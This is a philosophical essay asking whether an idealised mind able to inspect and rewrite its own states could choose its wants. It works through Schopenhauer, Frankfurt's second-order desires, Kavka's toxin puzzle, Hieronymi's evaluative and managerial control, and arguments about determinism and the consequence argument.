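# Could a Mind With Full Access to Its Own States Choose Its Own Wants?

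## What is being asked, and of what kind of mind?

People choose many of the things they do, but in the debate about free will, philosophers have long disagreed about whether people also choose what they want. The question is usually about humans, who have only weak and indirect control over their wants. A mind that could inspect and rewrite any of its own states would not have that limitation, so it is a useful test case. If even such a mind could not choose its wants, the obstacle would have to be something other than poor self-knowledge or self-control.

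The best-known negative answer, attributed to the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), is that a person can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills.

### Schopenhauer's saying

When Albert Einstein explained why he did not believe in free will, he quoted the saying "A man can do what he wants, but not want what he wants" and added that it had consoled him since his youth. The wording here comes from the English version on the website Sloww.

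Schopenhauer made his own argument in a prize essay for the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences, which had asked whether self-consciousness can prove that the human will is free. Janaway (2009), in his *Introduction* to the Cambridge translation, writes that Schopenhauer found the competition in a literary journal in April 1837. He won, and the title page of Schopenhauer's *The Two Fundamental Problems of Ethics* (2009 edition) dates the award, at Trondheim, to 26 January 1839.

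In the essay, much the same words appear as a question. *O pojęciu wolności u Schopenhauera*, a Polish article on his concept of freedom, quotes the German, "kannst du auch wollen was du willst" ("can you also will what you will?"). Schopenhauer puts this to someone who thinks that being free means doing what one wills. If the person answers yes, Schopenhauer can ask whether he also wills that deeper willing, and so on without end. He takes this to show that the everyday idea of freedom fails when applied to the will itself. He replaces it with the idea of freedom as the absence of necessity, and asks whether anything in human willing could escape necessity.

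Schopenhauer's outright assertion is narrower than the saying. In the extracts that Sloww's *Willing will* prints from an English translation, he grants that a person can do what he wills and adds that at any given moment "you can will only one definite thing". This claim covers only a single moment, so someone who can will only one thing on Monday might still do something that day that leads him to will something else on Tuesday.

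Schopenhauer would also have rejected that hope, but for a different reason. He held that each person's character is inborn and stays the same for life. In one of his examples, a man says he could give everything he owns to the poor if he willed it. The man cannot will it, because his opposing motives are too strong. If he had the character of a saint, he could will it, but then he could not keep himself from doing so. A mind able to rewrite its own character could give itself the saint's character, but it would then have to act as the saint does.

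Translation also causes difficulty, because the German verb *wollen* can mean "to will" or "to want". *Necessity, responsibility and character* (Janaway, 2012) explains that Schopenhauer uses the verb in a technical sense, in which an "act of will" is a willed bodily action, with no separate mental event that precedes and causes it. A person can wish for two incompatible things but will only the one he does. The English version of Einstein's remark uses "want", which shifts the subject from single actions to the lasting states behind them.

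### Wants about wants

Here, a want is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about, so desires, preferences and goals are all wants. An agent may have a want without acting on it. At midnight, someone may want both to sleep and to finish a book, but will act on only one of these wants.

Some wants are about other wants. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to these second-order wants in 1971, with the example of a drug addict who hates his addiction. This addict has two conflicting first-order wants, one to take the drug and one to stay off it. He also has a second-order want, which is for the want to stay off the drug to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug, he does something he wants to do, but he acts on a want he would rather not have. Frankfurt contrasts him with a second addict, who also takes the drug and differs only in his second-order wants.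 This man is glad to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt used the distinction to explain free will. Roughly, a person's will is free when their second-order wants settle which of their first-order wants prevails. The reluctant addict lacks this freedom. On Frankfurt's account, this freedom is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. He is therefore a compatibilist, someone who thinks an agent can choose freely in a deterministic world.

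The two orders of want do not have to conflict. In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), an essay on the ethics of self-modification, the philosopher Peter Suber borrows Frankfurt's distinction and describes a pianist who wants to play and also wants to keep or even strengthen that want. A second-order want also does not prevail simply because it is second-order. Suber imagines a machine that craves drink and has a finished remedy for the craving that it could install by pressing a button. He argues that if its desire to drink is stronger than its desire to quit, it will not press the button.

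### A mind with read access and write access

Suber's machine can read and understand its own source code, and it can revise that code, with each revision taking effect at once. Human beings mostly lack both powers. More generally, read access is the ability to find out one's own internal states, and write access is the ability to change those states directly. An edit is a deliberate change that an agent makes to itself using write access.

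Either power can exist without the other. A drinker may know when her craving comes, what sets it off and what it will make her do, and still be unable to delete it. Her read access is only partial, since she knows the craving as a feeling and knows nothing about the neurons involved, but a complete map of those neurons would not remove it either. Suber remarks that for human beings knowing what to do about a craving is the easy part, because programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous have some record of success, and that the hard part is doing it day after day.

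Drugs and surgery are the opposite case, since they can give a person rough write access without read access. A patient can take a drug that alters her moods and wants even though neither she nor her doctor could say exactly which states of her brain it has changed. The drug works on the brain directly rather than through argument or habit. Suber thinks human beings are already in this position with their own deep structure, because they have instruments that reach it but know very little about where to apply them.

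The idealised mind can inspect any of its states and change any of them. This does not give it complete self-knowledge, because it could know every state without understanding how they work together. Suber points out that human programmers struggle to follow programs far simpler than a mind, and he expects a machine to need long study before it understands its own code.

He also distinguishes self-modifications by their depth. Caffeine makes a person a little more alert for a few hours and leaves the structure of the mind alone, so the change is shallow. His examples of deep changes are more exotic:

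- seeing at a glance, without counting, how many objects are in a group of two hundred;
- putting chosen memories permanently out of reach;
- switching off hearing as easily as one closes one's eyes;
- believing whatever one wishes to believe, as soon as one wishes it;
- developing a second personality.

Suber does not decide where education and habit belong. They can instill a way of thinking so firmly that further education cannot change it, yet surgery can change things that no amount of education can.

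A tool's precision is separate from how deep its changes go. Suber holds that brain surgery, which is crude, and programming, which is precise, can each make deep or shallow changes. Humans have always had crude tools that make deep changes. A self-programming machine has something new, a tool that makes deep changes with perfect precision, altering only the line of code it is applied to. The idealised mind has such a tool for all of its states, including the ones that make it want things.

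### Four readings of the question

Suppose such a mind loves chess. It looks for opponents, studies old games and grows restless when it cannot play. It is indifferent to music. It can find the states that make up its love of chess, and it could replace them with states that would make it love music just as much. Nothing else would change. Afterwards the mind would still remember its games and know how to play, but it would no longer want to.

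This case is cleaner than the addict's. The addict already wants to be rid of his craving, so he has a reason to change before anyone offers him the means. The chess lover may be content with chess and have no second-order want that favours music. Both loves are harmless, so the mind has no obvious outside reason to prefer one.

Can this mind choose its wants? That depends on what the question means, and there are at least four things it could mean.

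The question could be whether the mind has the power to bring about a new want by deciding to. For example, the mind decides to love music, carries out the edit, and from then on loves music. If the decision reliably has that result, the answer is yes, whatever led the mind to make it. Schopenhauer never denied that people can do what they will when nothing prevents them, and for a mind with write access, replacing a want is one more action. Suber says that once a machine knew which changes to its code would reduce a craving, making them would be "an immense but nearly clerical job".

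A wider question is whether the mind could give itself any want at all, which success with music would not show. Some wants might take more memory than the mind has, or require abilities that no program can supply. Suber allows a self-revising machine control over nearly every aspect of itself, but he makes exceptions for the limits of its hardware and for problems that no computer can solve.

Another question is whether the mind could have decided otherwise. If it thinks the matter over and keeps chess, could it have picked music with the same memories, wants and surroundings, down to the last particle? Janaway finds a similar problem in Schopenhauer's essay, which is whether a person could have willed something different given everything that caused their action. Schopenhauer says no. He describes a man who has finished work at six o'clock and tells himself that he is free to take a walk,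 go to the theatre, climb the tower to watch the sunset, or leave town and never come back, and that he is going home to his wife just as freely. Schopenhauer compares him to water in a pond that says it could form waves, rush down a hillside or boil away, but is choosing to lie still. Water can do each of these things, but only when the right causes are present, and Schopenhauer thinks the same is true of the man. If the man went to the theatre just to prove Schopenhauer wrong, the wish to prove him wrong would be the cause.

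Write access does not obviously help here. The mind would love music if it decided to, and would go on loving chess if it decided to, but this leaves open whether both decisions were possible. Schopenhauer makes this point about a man who correctly believes that he can turn left if he wills it and right if he wills it. It does not follow that he could have willed either one.

The remaining question is whether the decision is ultimately the mind's own doing. If it picks music, it does so because of something in the mind, perhaps curiosity or a dislike of routine, and those are wants too. It may have given itself those wants in an earlier edit, but then it had some reason for that edit, and one can ask where that reason came from. The British philosopher Galen Strawson based a well-known argument on this regress.

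Whether the mind could have decided otherwise is a separate question, and it can have a different answer. A decision that depended on pure chance could have gone the other way, but it is hard to see how chance would make the decision more the mind's own. In the extracts that Sloww prints, Schopenhauer observes that a thing without any cause would be "absolutely accidental". He also kept the two questions separate. He denied that anyone could have acted differently in the same circumstances, but, as Janaway explains, he believed that people are truly responsible, though for their character rather than their individual deeds.

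### Three answers

One answer to the question about the chess-loving mind is no, because the mind is made of particles. The laws of nature and the earlier state of those particles and their surroundings already determine what the particles will do, including whether they will carry out the edit. This answer seems to address whether the mind could have decided otherwise.

Another answer is yes, because a mind that can represent itself and run any program that any computer can run can rewrite any part of itself. It could, for example, replace its love of chess with a love of music. This answer seems to address whether the mind can give itself any want at all.

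The third answer is also yes, but only within the laws of physics. The mind can acquire any want that a physical system could have, if some physical process could produce it with the time, energy and memory available. This too seems to concern the range of wants open to the mind, and whether its decision can bring about a new want at all. All three answers leave open what the mind would use to decide between chess and music.

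## Can anyone choose a want directly, and does editing one count as choosing it?

People cannot rewrite their own code, so if anyone has ever chosen a want directly, they did it without editing. If people can sometimes want something just by deciding to, write access would only extend an ability they already have. If they cannot, a mind that edits itself might gain a want without choosing it in the ordinary sense.

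### Wanting by deciding to

The philosopher William Alston argued that people lack voluntary control over attitudes such as beliefs, because the will plays no causal part in forming them. Steup (2017) disagrees in *Believing intentionally*. In his examples, people with reasons for and against a belief deliberate about which attitude to take, then acquire one because they decided to. People seem able to acquire desires this way too. A woman with a job offer abroad may waver for weeks, decide to go, and from then on want to go. But she already had good reasons to want the job, and her decision may only have ended the wavering. Her case does not show that she could have decided to want a job with nothing to recommend it.

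In 1964 the linguists Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal pointed out that "Pick up this pear!" is a normal command and "Want this pear!" is not, and concluded that wanting is not subject to a person's will. Psychologists later assumed that ordinary people see mental states as involuntary. In *Folk Attributions of Control and Intentionality Over Mental States*, Cusimano and Goodwin (2017) asked people directly whether they see them that way.

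In their first study, 143 students rated short descriptions of behaviour and mental states, such as a man craving chocolate, on seven-point scales. Later studies used fuller stories. In one story a student called Katy struggles through a chemistry exam that could cost her a place at a top medical school. Some participants read that she walked out shivering, others that she felt angry at her professor, wanted to leave a bad course evaluation, believed that the professor deserved one, or filled one in. In one of these studies, 149 people recruited online rated how much control the characters had. The averages, where 7 is the most control, were:

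| What the character does or feels | Student ratings | Online ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable reaction, such as shivering | 2.51 | 2.09 |
| Emotion | 3.71 | 4.26 |
| Desire | 4.03 | 4.96 |
| Belief | 4.54 | 5.09 |
| Intentional act | 5.98 | 6.32 |

A separate group of 146 people judged whether the characters had chosen their states, and the average rating for desires was 5.48 out of 7. So people credit each other with a fair amount of control over their wants, though less than over their actions. They could be wrong. The questions also didn't specify how Katy would exercise her control. She might stop wanting to punish her professor because she realises the exam was fair, or she might go for a run until the want passes.

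Hunter, in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, holds that people cannot simply choose to want something, but they can choose what to be and do, and those choices settle many of their wants. For example, Henry decides to become a cyclist. He now wants better shoes, more endurance for the hills and, as he learns from experience, spare inner tubes, though he never decided to want any of these. People can also get rid of such wants. Sarah, a soccer coach, wants more training, but the courses would fill her weekends, so she gives up coaching and no longer wants the training.

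Hunter uses "want" in an unusual sense, to mean lacking something one needs, so a rusty gear literally wants oil. The cycling example also works in the usual sense, because someone who takes up cycling will normally start looking for better shoes. In either sense, Henry got these wants by choosing to take up cycling, and he presumably chose it because something about it already appealed to him.

### The toxin puzzle

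A cleaner test would give someone a strong reason to have an attitude and no other reason for it. Kavka (1983) devised such a test for intentions in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts completely will detect whether she has the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin, because the money will arrive hours before the time for drinking and she is free to change her mind once she has it.

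She cannot get the million by planning to form the intention tonight and then leave the toxin alone once she is paid. If that is her plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink the toxin, so the scanner will not detect the intention.

Drinking the toxin would gain her nothing, because by ten in the morning the money will either be in her account or not, and nothing she does in the afternoon can change that. She knows this tonight, which undermines any attempt to resolve to drink it, even though a million dollars would be worth a day's illness. She then plans to intend now and change her mind after midnight. This fails for the same reason as her first plan, because someone who plans to change her mind does not yet have the intention and, Kavka says, at most intends to form it.

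She could give herself a separate reason to drink the toxin. If she doesn't drink it, she might have a contract give her fortune to a political party she detests, or have a hitman kill her. The billionaire's terms forbid such arrangements, along with hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

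Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, meaning features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If an intention were a command that one gives oneself, the person offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. But she sees nothing to value in drinking it. Kavka also concludes that someone can have reasons to intend to do something without having reasons to do it. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it. Kavka compares this with belief. People cannot believe whatever they want to, because evidence constrains them, and reasons for action constrain their intentions in the same way.

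Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, gives a more ordinary example. Someone has no intention of marrying their partner. This makes the partner unhappy, though the partner cares much more about the intention than about the wedding. The person would happily have the intention if no wedding had to follow, but cannot form it on those terms. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that intentions tend to lead to actions, so every reason against the wedding is also a reason against intending it. Perhaps nobody ever has enough reason to intend something without also having enough reason to do it. Hieronymi replies that even if the person believed, rightly or wrongly, that the partner's unhappiness was reason enough to intend, they still could not form the intention for that reason. Kolodny's objection looks weaker still in the toxin case, because the million would be worth having even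 if the intention led to a day's illness.

The puzzle is about intentions, and a person can want to do something without intending to do it. But a similar offer raises a similar problem for wants. Suppose the billionaire pays the woman if, at midnight, she wants to drink the toxin for its own sake. The money gives her a reason to have the want but doesn't make the toxin any more attractive, so she would probably find the want just as hard to form as the intention.

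A mind with write access could get around this by installing the want or the intention to drink a minute before midnight, and the scanner would detect it. A hypnotist would use the same method, which the terms forbid, presumably because it would work. The mind would also have to forget any plan to delete the intention at dawn, because with that plan in place it would still be planning not to drink.

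### Judging and managing

Hieronymi explains such cases by distinguishing two ways of controlling an attitude. A person exercises evaluative control when she makes up her mind about what the attitude concerns. For example, she considers whether the butler did it, concludes that he did, and in doing so comes to believe it. She exercises managerial control when she acts on herself to produce an attitude, much as she might act on any other object.

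In an interview with Marshall, *forgiveness blame reasons*, Hieronymi describes someone who would feel much better if she could believe that everything will be okay. That comfort cannot help convince her, as a good test result would, because it is not evidence. But she can respond to the prospect of comfort by managing herself, for instance by taking anti-anxiety medication.

Neither of these is believing at will, which would mean believing something directly because the belief would be good to have, as one can raise a hand because raising it would be useful. In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), Hieronymi argues that people can neither believe nor intend at will, because such attitudes are a person's view of something. Someone who represents a claim as true to win a bet shows that she thinks the bet is worth winning, but not whether she thinks the claim is true. Likewise, nobody can find a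 thing valuable just because doing so would be useful.

A mind that edits its own wants is still exercising managerial control, even though it needs no medication and does not have to wait. Hieronymi considers a similar case, in which a person could produce a belief in herself almost instantly, by a single basic action. She says that this person would still be exercising managerial control, only very efficiently. Making edits faster or more precise does not turn managerial control into the other kind.

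Read access does not obviously improve evaluative control either. Someone who wonders whether the butler did it has to think about the butler, and Hieronymi does not see how being aware of their own mind would give them more control over their conclusion. It would mainly help them manage themselves, as knowing where a dog is helps its owner control it.

She does allow that people must be able to reflect on their assumptions to question them. This could matter a good deal for a mind that can read all its states. It might discover that it is indifferent to music only because it once accepted a bad argument that music is trivial, and it could then reconsider. Write access might help it reconsider well, perhaps by sharpening its hearing, but it would still have to listen and decide.

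### Two ways to come to love music

Suppose the chess lover's usual opponents have moved away and an orchestra has moved in next door. Loving music would now be convenient, so the mind replaces its love of chess with a love of music. This is managerial control. Convenience is a reason to have the new love, but it has no bearing on whether music is worth loving.

The mind could also go next door and listen. It might go out of curiosity, notice how a fugue turns its theme upside down, and enjoy this as it enjoys a clever combination in chess. Over some weeks it comes to think the music is worth returning to. The mind decides only to listen, not to love music, and any love that follows is a response to what it hears. It might also find the music dull. The edit removes that risk, because the mind can install the love whatever it thinks of the music.

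The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a test that asks people why they are doing something, in the sense of what their reasons are. Hieronymi extends it to attitudes. Asked why it loves music, the mind that listened can talk about fugues. The mind that edited itself can talk about its missing opponents and the orchestra next door, which explains why it gave itself the love but not what it sees in music.

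A thorough edit would blur this contrast. A convincing love of music would presumably include noticing and enjoying the things other music lovers do, so a week later the edited mind could also talk about fugues. If its love would also fade after enough bad concerts, the edited mind would be responding to music much as the other mind does. The two loves would still differ in how they began, but it is not clear that this would matter for long.

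The distinction hardly applies to some wants. A craving for salt is not an opinion about salt, and someone may have no reasons to give for it. Hieronymi looks for evaluative control only where one can sensibly ask for a person's reasons. If that is right, a mind that installed a craving for salt would not have skipped any judgement it should have made. Such a want can only be controlled by managing it, and write access would be the ideal tool for that.

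### Strong reasons and a forgetting pill

Ordinary people seem to recognise something like Kavka's limit. In *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2021) gave each of 939 adults one of four stories. In one, a captain called Jeremiah hears on the radio that a storm is brewing. Some participants read that his boat was fitted out for hard weather, so a storm would be unpleasant but not catastrophic. Others read that it was old and in need of repair, so a storm would be very dangerous. The researchers also varied how reliable the weather station was.

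The participants then rated how easy it would be for Jeremiah to form the desire to get caught in a severe storm, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). They rated two methods. He could think about what would happen in the storm, or he could take a pill that made him forget the condition of his boat. Across the four stories, the average ratings were:

| How the character tries to change the desire | Bad outcome | Very bad outcome |
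|---|---|---|
| By thinking about what would happen | 4.24 | 3.86 |
| By taking a pill to forget the stakes | 3.11 | 3.52 |

So participants thought that a stronger reason against a desire makes the desire harder to acquire by thinking. Cusimano and colleagues conclude that people see reasons as limiting what someone can simply decide to want, as long as the person is aware of those reasons. Similarly, participants thought that strong evidence generally made it harder to believe the opposite, but the researchers found no reliable difference between strong and weak evidence when the character could take a pill to forget how good the evidence was.

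The effect on desires is small. The averages for thinking differ by 0.38 points, while individual ratings typically varied by almost two points around the average. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so participants treated a strong reason as difficult but not impossible to overcome. The reversal with the pill is partly to be expected, because the captain of the sound boat would forget the fact that made the storm bearable, which should make the storm harder to want.

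Participants also thought desires were easier to change by thinking than with the pill, with overall averages of 4.05 and 3.32. This doesn't show what they would think about editing a desire directly, because the pill only removes a piece of information. A pill that directly made Jeremiah want the storm would be much closer to what a mind with write access could do.

### An edit made for good reasons

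Editing a want might still count as choosing it, even if editing is only a kind of managing. People often manage themselves on purpose, by avoiding certain company or taking medication for their moods, and they may regard the resulting changes as their own. If a mind thinks carefully about whether to love music and edits itself for good reasons, its new love seems as much its own as one that grew out of long reconsideration.

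Work on manipulation gives this reply some support. Philosophers in this field ask why a person seems less responsible when someone else has implanted an attitude in her. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a family of "bypassing views", on which it matters whether the attitude arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacities for control over her mental life. A mind that edits itself after careful thought uses those capacities rather than bypassing them, as a secret implant would.

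Buckareff instead argues, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, that direct manipulation changes the causal process behind an action so much that the manipulated person no longer exercises intentional agency at all. A mind that edits itself has no outside manipulator, so it is not an obvious case of this problem.

Hieronymi's account also allows this reply, because a person can be responsible for the same attitude in two ways. She imagines a prize committee member who is not supposed to know who the candidates are, but who stays in a conversation she should have left and comes to believe that candidate four is Jones. We can ask the member for her evidence, as with any belief. We can also criticise her for letting herself find out, much as we might criticise a dog owner for the dog's behaviour. The edited mind is responsible for its love of music at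 least in this second way, since it is in charge of its wants. It also exercised evaluative control when it decided to edit.

How far the reply succeeds depends on what the mind's reasons were about. Suppose the mind has listened to music for a year and become convinced that it is worth loving, but remains unmoved, so it edits its feelings to match its opinion. Its reasons for the edit are then largely reasons for loving music, and the edit differs little from a considered change of mind. At the other extreme is a mind that installs a desire to drink a toxin because a billionaire pays for it. That mind has chosen the desire without coming to see anything desirable in the toxin. The mind that edits itself because an orchestra has moved in next door is closer to this second case.

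Some attitudes may lose their point if a person produces them by managing her own mind. Hieronymi says that taking a pill that eliminates resentment would not count as forgiveness. To forgive, a person has to change her view of the wrongdoer while still holding that the wrong was serious. The origin of a love of music probably matters less, since someone who acquired it in an odd way can still enjoy a concert.

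Hieronymi would object if the reply went further and made editing the basis of all responsibility for oneself. Editing oneself is an action, so it can't explain what makes a person responsible for her actions at all.

### Becoming more of a self

Managing one's wants might even strengthen the self that does it. Kammerer (2020) argues in *Self-building technologies* that some technologies could make their users more fully selves. In one of his two imaginary examples, Emma loves her husband Charles and wants to be faithful to him. Charles is kind and clever but not good-looking, and Emma is very sensitive to male beauty. Whenever she goes out, she develops crushes on handsome strangers, then resents Charles and starts fights that she later regrets. She was happiest during a two-week holiday in a Scottish village inhabited only by a few old couples.

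For her thirtieth birthday Emma receives augmented-reality glasses, and she buys an app for them called iFidelity. She rates thousands of faces to teach the app her taste. The app then slightly alters the faces she would find attractive so that she no longer does. It alters each person's face the same way every time, so she can still recognise people. The crushes largely stop, and so does the resentment.

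Kammerer holds that a creature needs some psychological coherence, some ability to represent its own mind accurately, and some control over its behaviour and thinking to be a self. All three come in degrees. Infants and chimpanzees have less of them than adult humans do, and people tend to regard them as less than full selves. He argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if having more of the three stopped making a creature more of a self at exactly the level normal adults have reached. So a creature with more coherence, self-knowledge and control than a normal adult would probably be more of a self.

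The app gives Emma a little more control, because her reactions now fit her deliberate intentions. Her feelings also conflict a little less with each other, and her picture of herself as a contented wife is a little more accurate. Kammerer concedes that this last gain comes about in a peculiar way, because her mind has changed to fit the picture without her getting better at observing it.

One objection is that the app only changes what Emma sees, as moving to the Scottish village would. She still has the disposition to fall for handsome men, which would show again if she took the glasses off. Kammerer takes this seriously. He replies, among other things, that the glasses might count as part of her mind, and that a more closely integrated device would change Emma herself. The objection doesn't apply to a mind with write access, because it could delete the disposition.

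If Kammerer is right, managing one's own wants can make a person more of a self, and an edit could do so more thoroughly than any app. But his argument depends on there being a conflict for the technology to remove. Emma, like Frankfurt's reluctant addict, has wants that she wishes she did not have. The contented chess lover has no such conflict, so replacing its love of chess with a love of music would not make it more coherent or give it more control.

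Coherence also doesn't determine which of two conflicting wants to change. With full write access, Emma could end her conflict by deleting either her attraction to strangers or her wish to be faithful and her guilt about the crushes. Kammerer counts the first edit as a gain in control because it brings her reactions into line with her considered intentions. Hieronymi, citing the philosopher Gary Watson, asks why a person should be identified with the part of her that reflects and approves. Emma would probably answer that she loves Charles, but her love is also a want she could edit.

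## If the behaviour of every particle is fixed, does the mind still choose its wants?

Emma could edit her love for Charles, but that love is presumably a state of her brain, which is made of particles. According to the first of the three answers, a mind made of particles does not choose its wants, because the laws of nature and the past fix every edit it makes.

### One rule for the mind and its edits

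We can write determinism as a rule, *f*, that takes each complete state of the world to the next. If *s*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, then *s*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*s*(*t*)). Time may not come in steps, but steps make the idea easier to follow.

Even when a mind edits the rules it runs on, *f* stays the same, because the mind stores those rules in its memory and they are therefore part of the state. If it edits itself to spend a free evening looking for a concert instead of a chess opponent, the edit changes only its state.

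A very simple mind shows how this works. Its state has two entries, its current want and the number of evenings it has gone without an opponent. The rule is that while it wants chess and the number is below three, the number goes up by one. When the number is three, the want changes to music and the number returns to zero. After that nothing changes. Starting from chess and zero, the states are:

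(chess, 0) → (chess, 1) → (chess, 2) → (chess, 3) → (music, 0) → (music, 0)

The same rule covers every step, including the fourth, where the mind edits its want. If the mind could also edit how many evenings it will put up with, that number would be a third entry in the state, and a slightly longer rule would cover it. Letting the mind edit more of itself adds entries to the state, but each state still has exactly one successor. A more realistic mind would weigh reasons instead of counting evenings, but the weighing would also be a series of states.

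Determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the edit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* points out that chaotic systems can be deterministic and still very hard to predict. It is also not settled whether our world is deterministic, since on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the basic laws only give probabilities.

### The consequence argument

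The best-known argument that determinism rules out choice is the consequence argument, which the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen set out in 1983. He argued that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and of events long before our birth. Neither is up to us, so their consequences, including our acts, are not up to us either.

Van Inwagen also gave a formal version. H is a complete description of the world at some moment before any agents existed, L is all the laws of nature, and P is the statement that the mind replaces its love of chess with a love of music on Friday. "□p" means that p is logically necessary, and "p ⊃ q" means that if p is true, so is q. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is true.

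The argument uses two rules. Rule Alpha allows the step from □p to Np, because no one has a choice about a logical necessity. Rule Beta allows the step from Np and N(p ⊃ q) to Nq. Van Inwagen illustrates Beta with an exploding sun. If no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on earth ends if it does, then no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

Applied to the edit, the argument goes as follows:

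1. □((H & L) ⊃ P). This is what determinism means for the edit.
2. □(H ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This is line 1 in another form.
3. N(H ⊃ (L ⊃ P)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. No one has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L ⊃ P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. No one has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta, so no one has a choice about the edit, and that includes the mind that makes it.

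Lines 4 and 6 still apply to a mind with write access. It can delete its memories and rewrite its own program, but it cannot change the past or the laws that govern its hardware.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid, using the example of a coin that nobody tosses, though someone could have. The coin does not land heads, and no one had a choice about that, because no one could have made it land heads. Likewise, no one had a choice about its not landing tails. If Beta were valid, it would follow that no one had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But someone did have that choice, because they could have tossed the coin.

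Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. In the new version, no one can do anything such that, if they did it, p might be false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because tossing it might have produced heads. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield proposed a shorter repair in 1998. They start from the premise that no one has a choice about the past and the laws taken together, and add that no one has a choice about anything these logically entail. Since the past and the laws entail the edit, no one has a choice about the edit. Both versions still assume that no one has a choice about the past and the laws.

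### The mind as part of the physics

Compatibilists often begin by arguing that a person is part of physics. In the blog post *Thou Art Physics*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument and suggests that people think fixed physics leaves them nothing to do because they imagine "me" and "physics" as rival causes of the future. Nobody wonders whether a hand picks something up or only the fingers, thumb and palm do, because anyone can see that these make up the hand. The same mistake is easier to make about decisions, because nobody can see how atoms make them up.

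On this view, the chess lover's deliberation is one of the physical processes that lead to the edit. If the deliberation had gone differently, the edit would not have happened. So the mind would be wrong to stop deliberating on the grounds that it will love music by Friday whatever it decides. Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

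Yudkowsky goes further and argues that choice and control require determinism, at least in the parts of the world that an agent controls. He calls this position "Requiredism". A mind could not weigh chess against music, or carry out its decision, if its thoughts followed no order.

A reader commenting on the post objected that people want to know whether they have free will, and learning that they are part of physics does not tell them. The consequence argument raises the same difficulty. It is consistent with deliberation causing the edit, but it implies that no one has a choice about how the deliberation goes.

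An older compatibilist reply, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1912, is that "the mind could have done otherwise" means it would have done otherwise if it had chosen to. On this reading, the consequence argument has true premises and a false conclusion, because the mind would not have changed the past even if it had chosen to, but would have kept its love of chess if it had chosen to.

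This reading makes abilities too easy to have. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) considers someone with an obsession so deep that he could never even try to act against it. It may be true that he would succeed if he tried, but most people would say he is unable to. Write access makes the problem worse. Suppose a mind is so horrified by the thought of losing its interest in chess that it could never decide to delete that interest. If it did decide to, the edit would work perfectly, so on Moore's reading this mind could have given up chess, just like a mind that was seriously considering it.

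The American philosopher David Lewis gave a subtler reply in 1981. Suppose that the past and the laws of nature lead the mind to keep its desire for chess. If it had made the edit instead, the past or the laws would have had to be different. Lewis accepts that some law would then have been broken, but he denies that the edit would have broken it or caused anything else to break it. So the compatibilist only has to say that the mind can do something it would do only if the laws were different, which is not the same as having power over the laws.

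Lewis's distinction shows that compatibilists need not claim that anyone has magical powers. But even the weaker ability is hard to accept, because it is natural to think that agents can do only what the actual past and laws allow. In a deterministic world, that would leave the mind with one option.

Other compatibilists accept that the mind had only one option but deny that this matters. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that Luther still acted freely, as the author of what he did. Frankfurt's account of free will in terms of second-order wants does not require other options either. If authorship is enough, a mind that edits itself after careful thought has chosen its new want. But its authorship of the edit depends on the wants it already had, and Galen Strawson's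 regress applies to those wants whether or not determinism is true.

### What a deterministic machine can do

The American computer scientist John McCarthy wanted a sense of "can" that would apply even to simple deterministic machines. McCarthy (2000) treats the world as a system of machines that send each other signals. To find out what a machine can do, we imagine cutting its output wires and sending signals along them by hand. The machine can bring about an outcome if some sequence of signals would produce it. The test does not use the rule that determines which signals the machine will actually send.

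In his example, three machines each hold a number that starts at zero. At each step, machine 2 adds to its number the signal from machine 1 and twice the signal from machine 3. Machine 1 sends a 2 when its own number is zero and a 1 otherwise. Machine 3 stays at zero and sends only zeros. Machine 2's number therefore goes straight from 0 to 2 and never decreases, so it is never 1.

Machine 1 could have put machine 2 at 1 by sending a signal of 1 at the start. McCarthy describes such cases with the phrase "I can, but I won't", which he credits to Sarah McCarthy at the age of four. Machine 3 cannot put machine 2 at 1, because the signal from machine 1 moves machine 2 past 1 on the first step, whatever machine 3 sends.

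McCarthy argues that a reasoning machine should use roughly this sense of "can" when it decides what to do. Before it has finished reasoning, it has not worked out what it will do, so it should consider everything its outputs could achieve. The chess lover likewise compares a future with chess and a future with music, and it would not help to start by ruling out the one it will not pick.

What a machine can do also depends on where one cuts. If the cut comes at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take him over it. If it comes at the nerves to his muscles, he cannot jump over the building but can ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned. If it comes further in, at an imagined "organ of will" that passes decisions to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's private number, because he does not know it. One could keep narrowing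 the notion of "can" until a person can do only what he actually does. McCarthy thinks a notion this narrow would be superfluous, but he finds the others useful for different purposes.

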